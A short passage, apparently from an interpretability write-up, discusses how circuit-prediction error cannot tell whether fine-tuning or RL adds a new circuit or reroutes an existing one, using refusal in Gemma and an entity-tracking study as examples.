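A more basic problem is that the error doesn't show whether a circuit is new or rerouted. Refusal in Gemma may have been rerouting, yet predictions from the base model's responses picked the wrong features. Conversely, a model could gain a new circuit for one task while the old explanation kept predicting its behaviour on every other task. A developer who wants to know whether RL added an ability or drew out an existing one would learn little from either result. In the entity-tracking study, for example, the old circuit still worked in the fine-tuned models, but training may have recruited the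 extra heads, or they may already have been doing the same job unnoticed.
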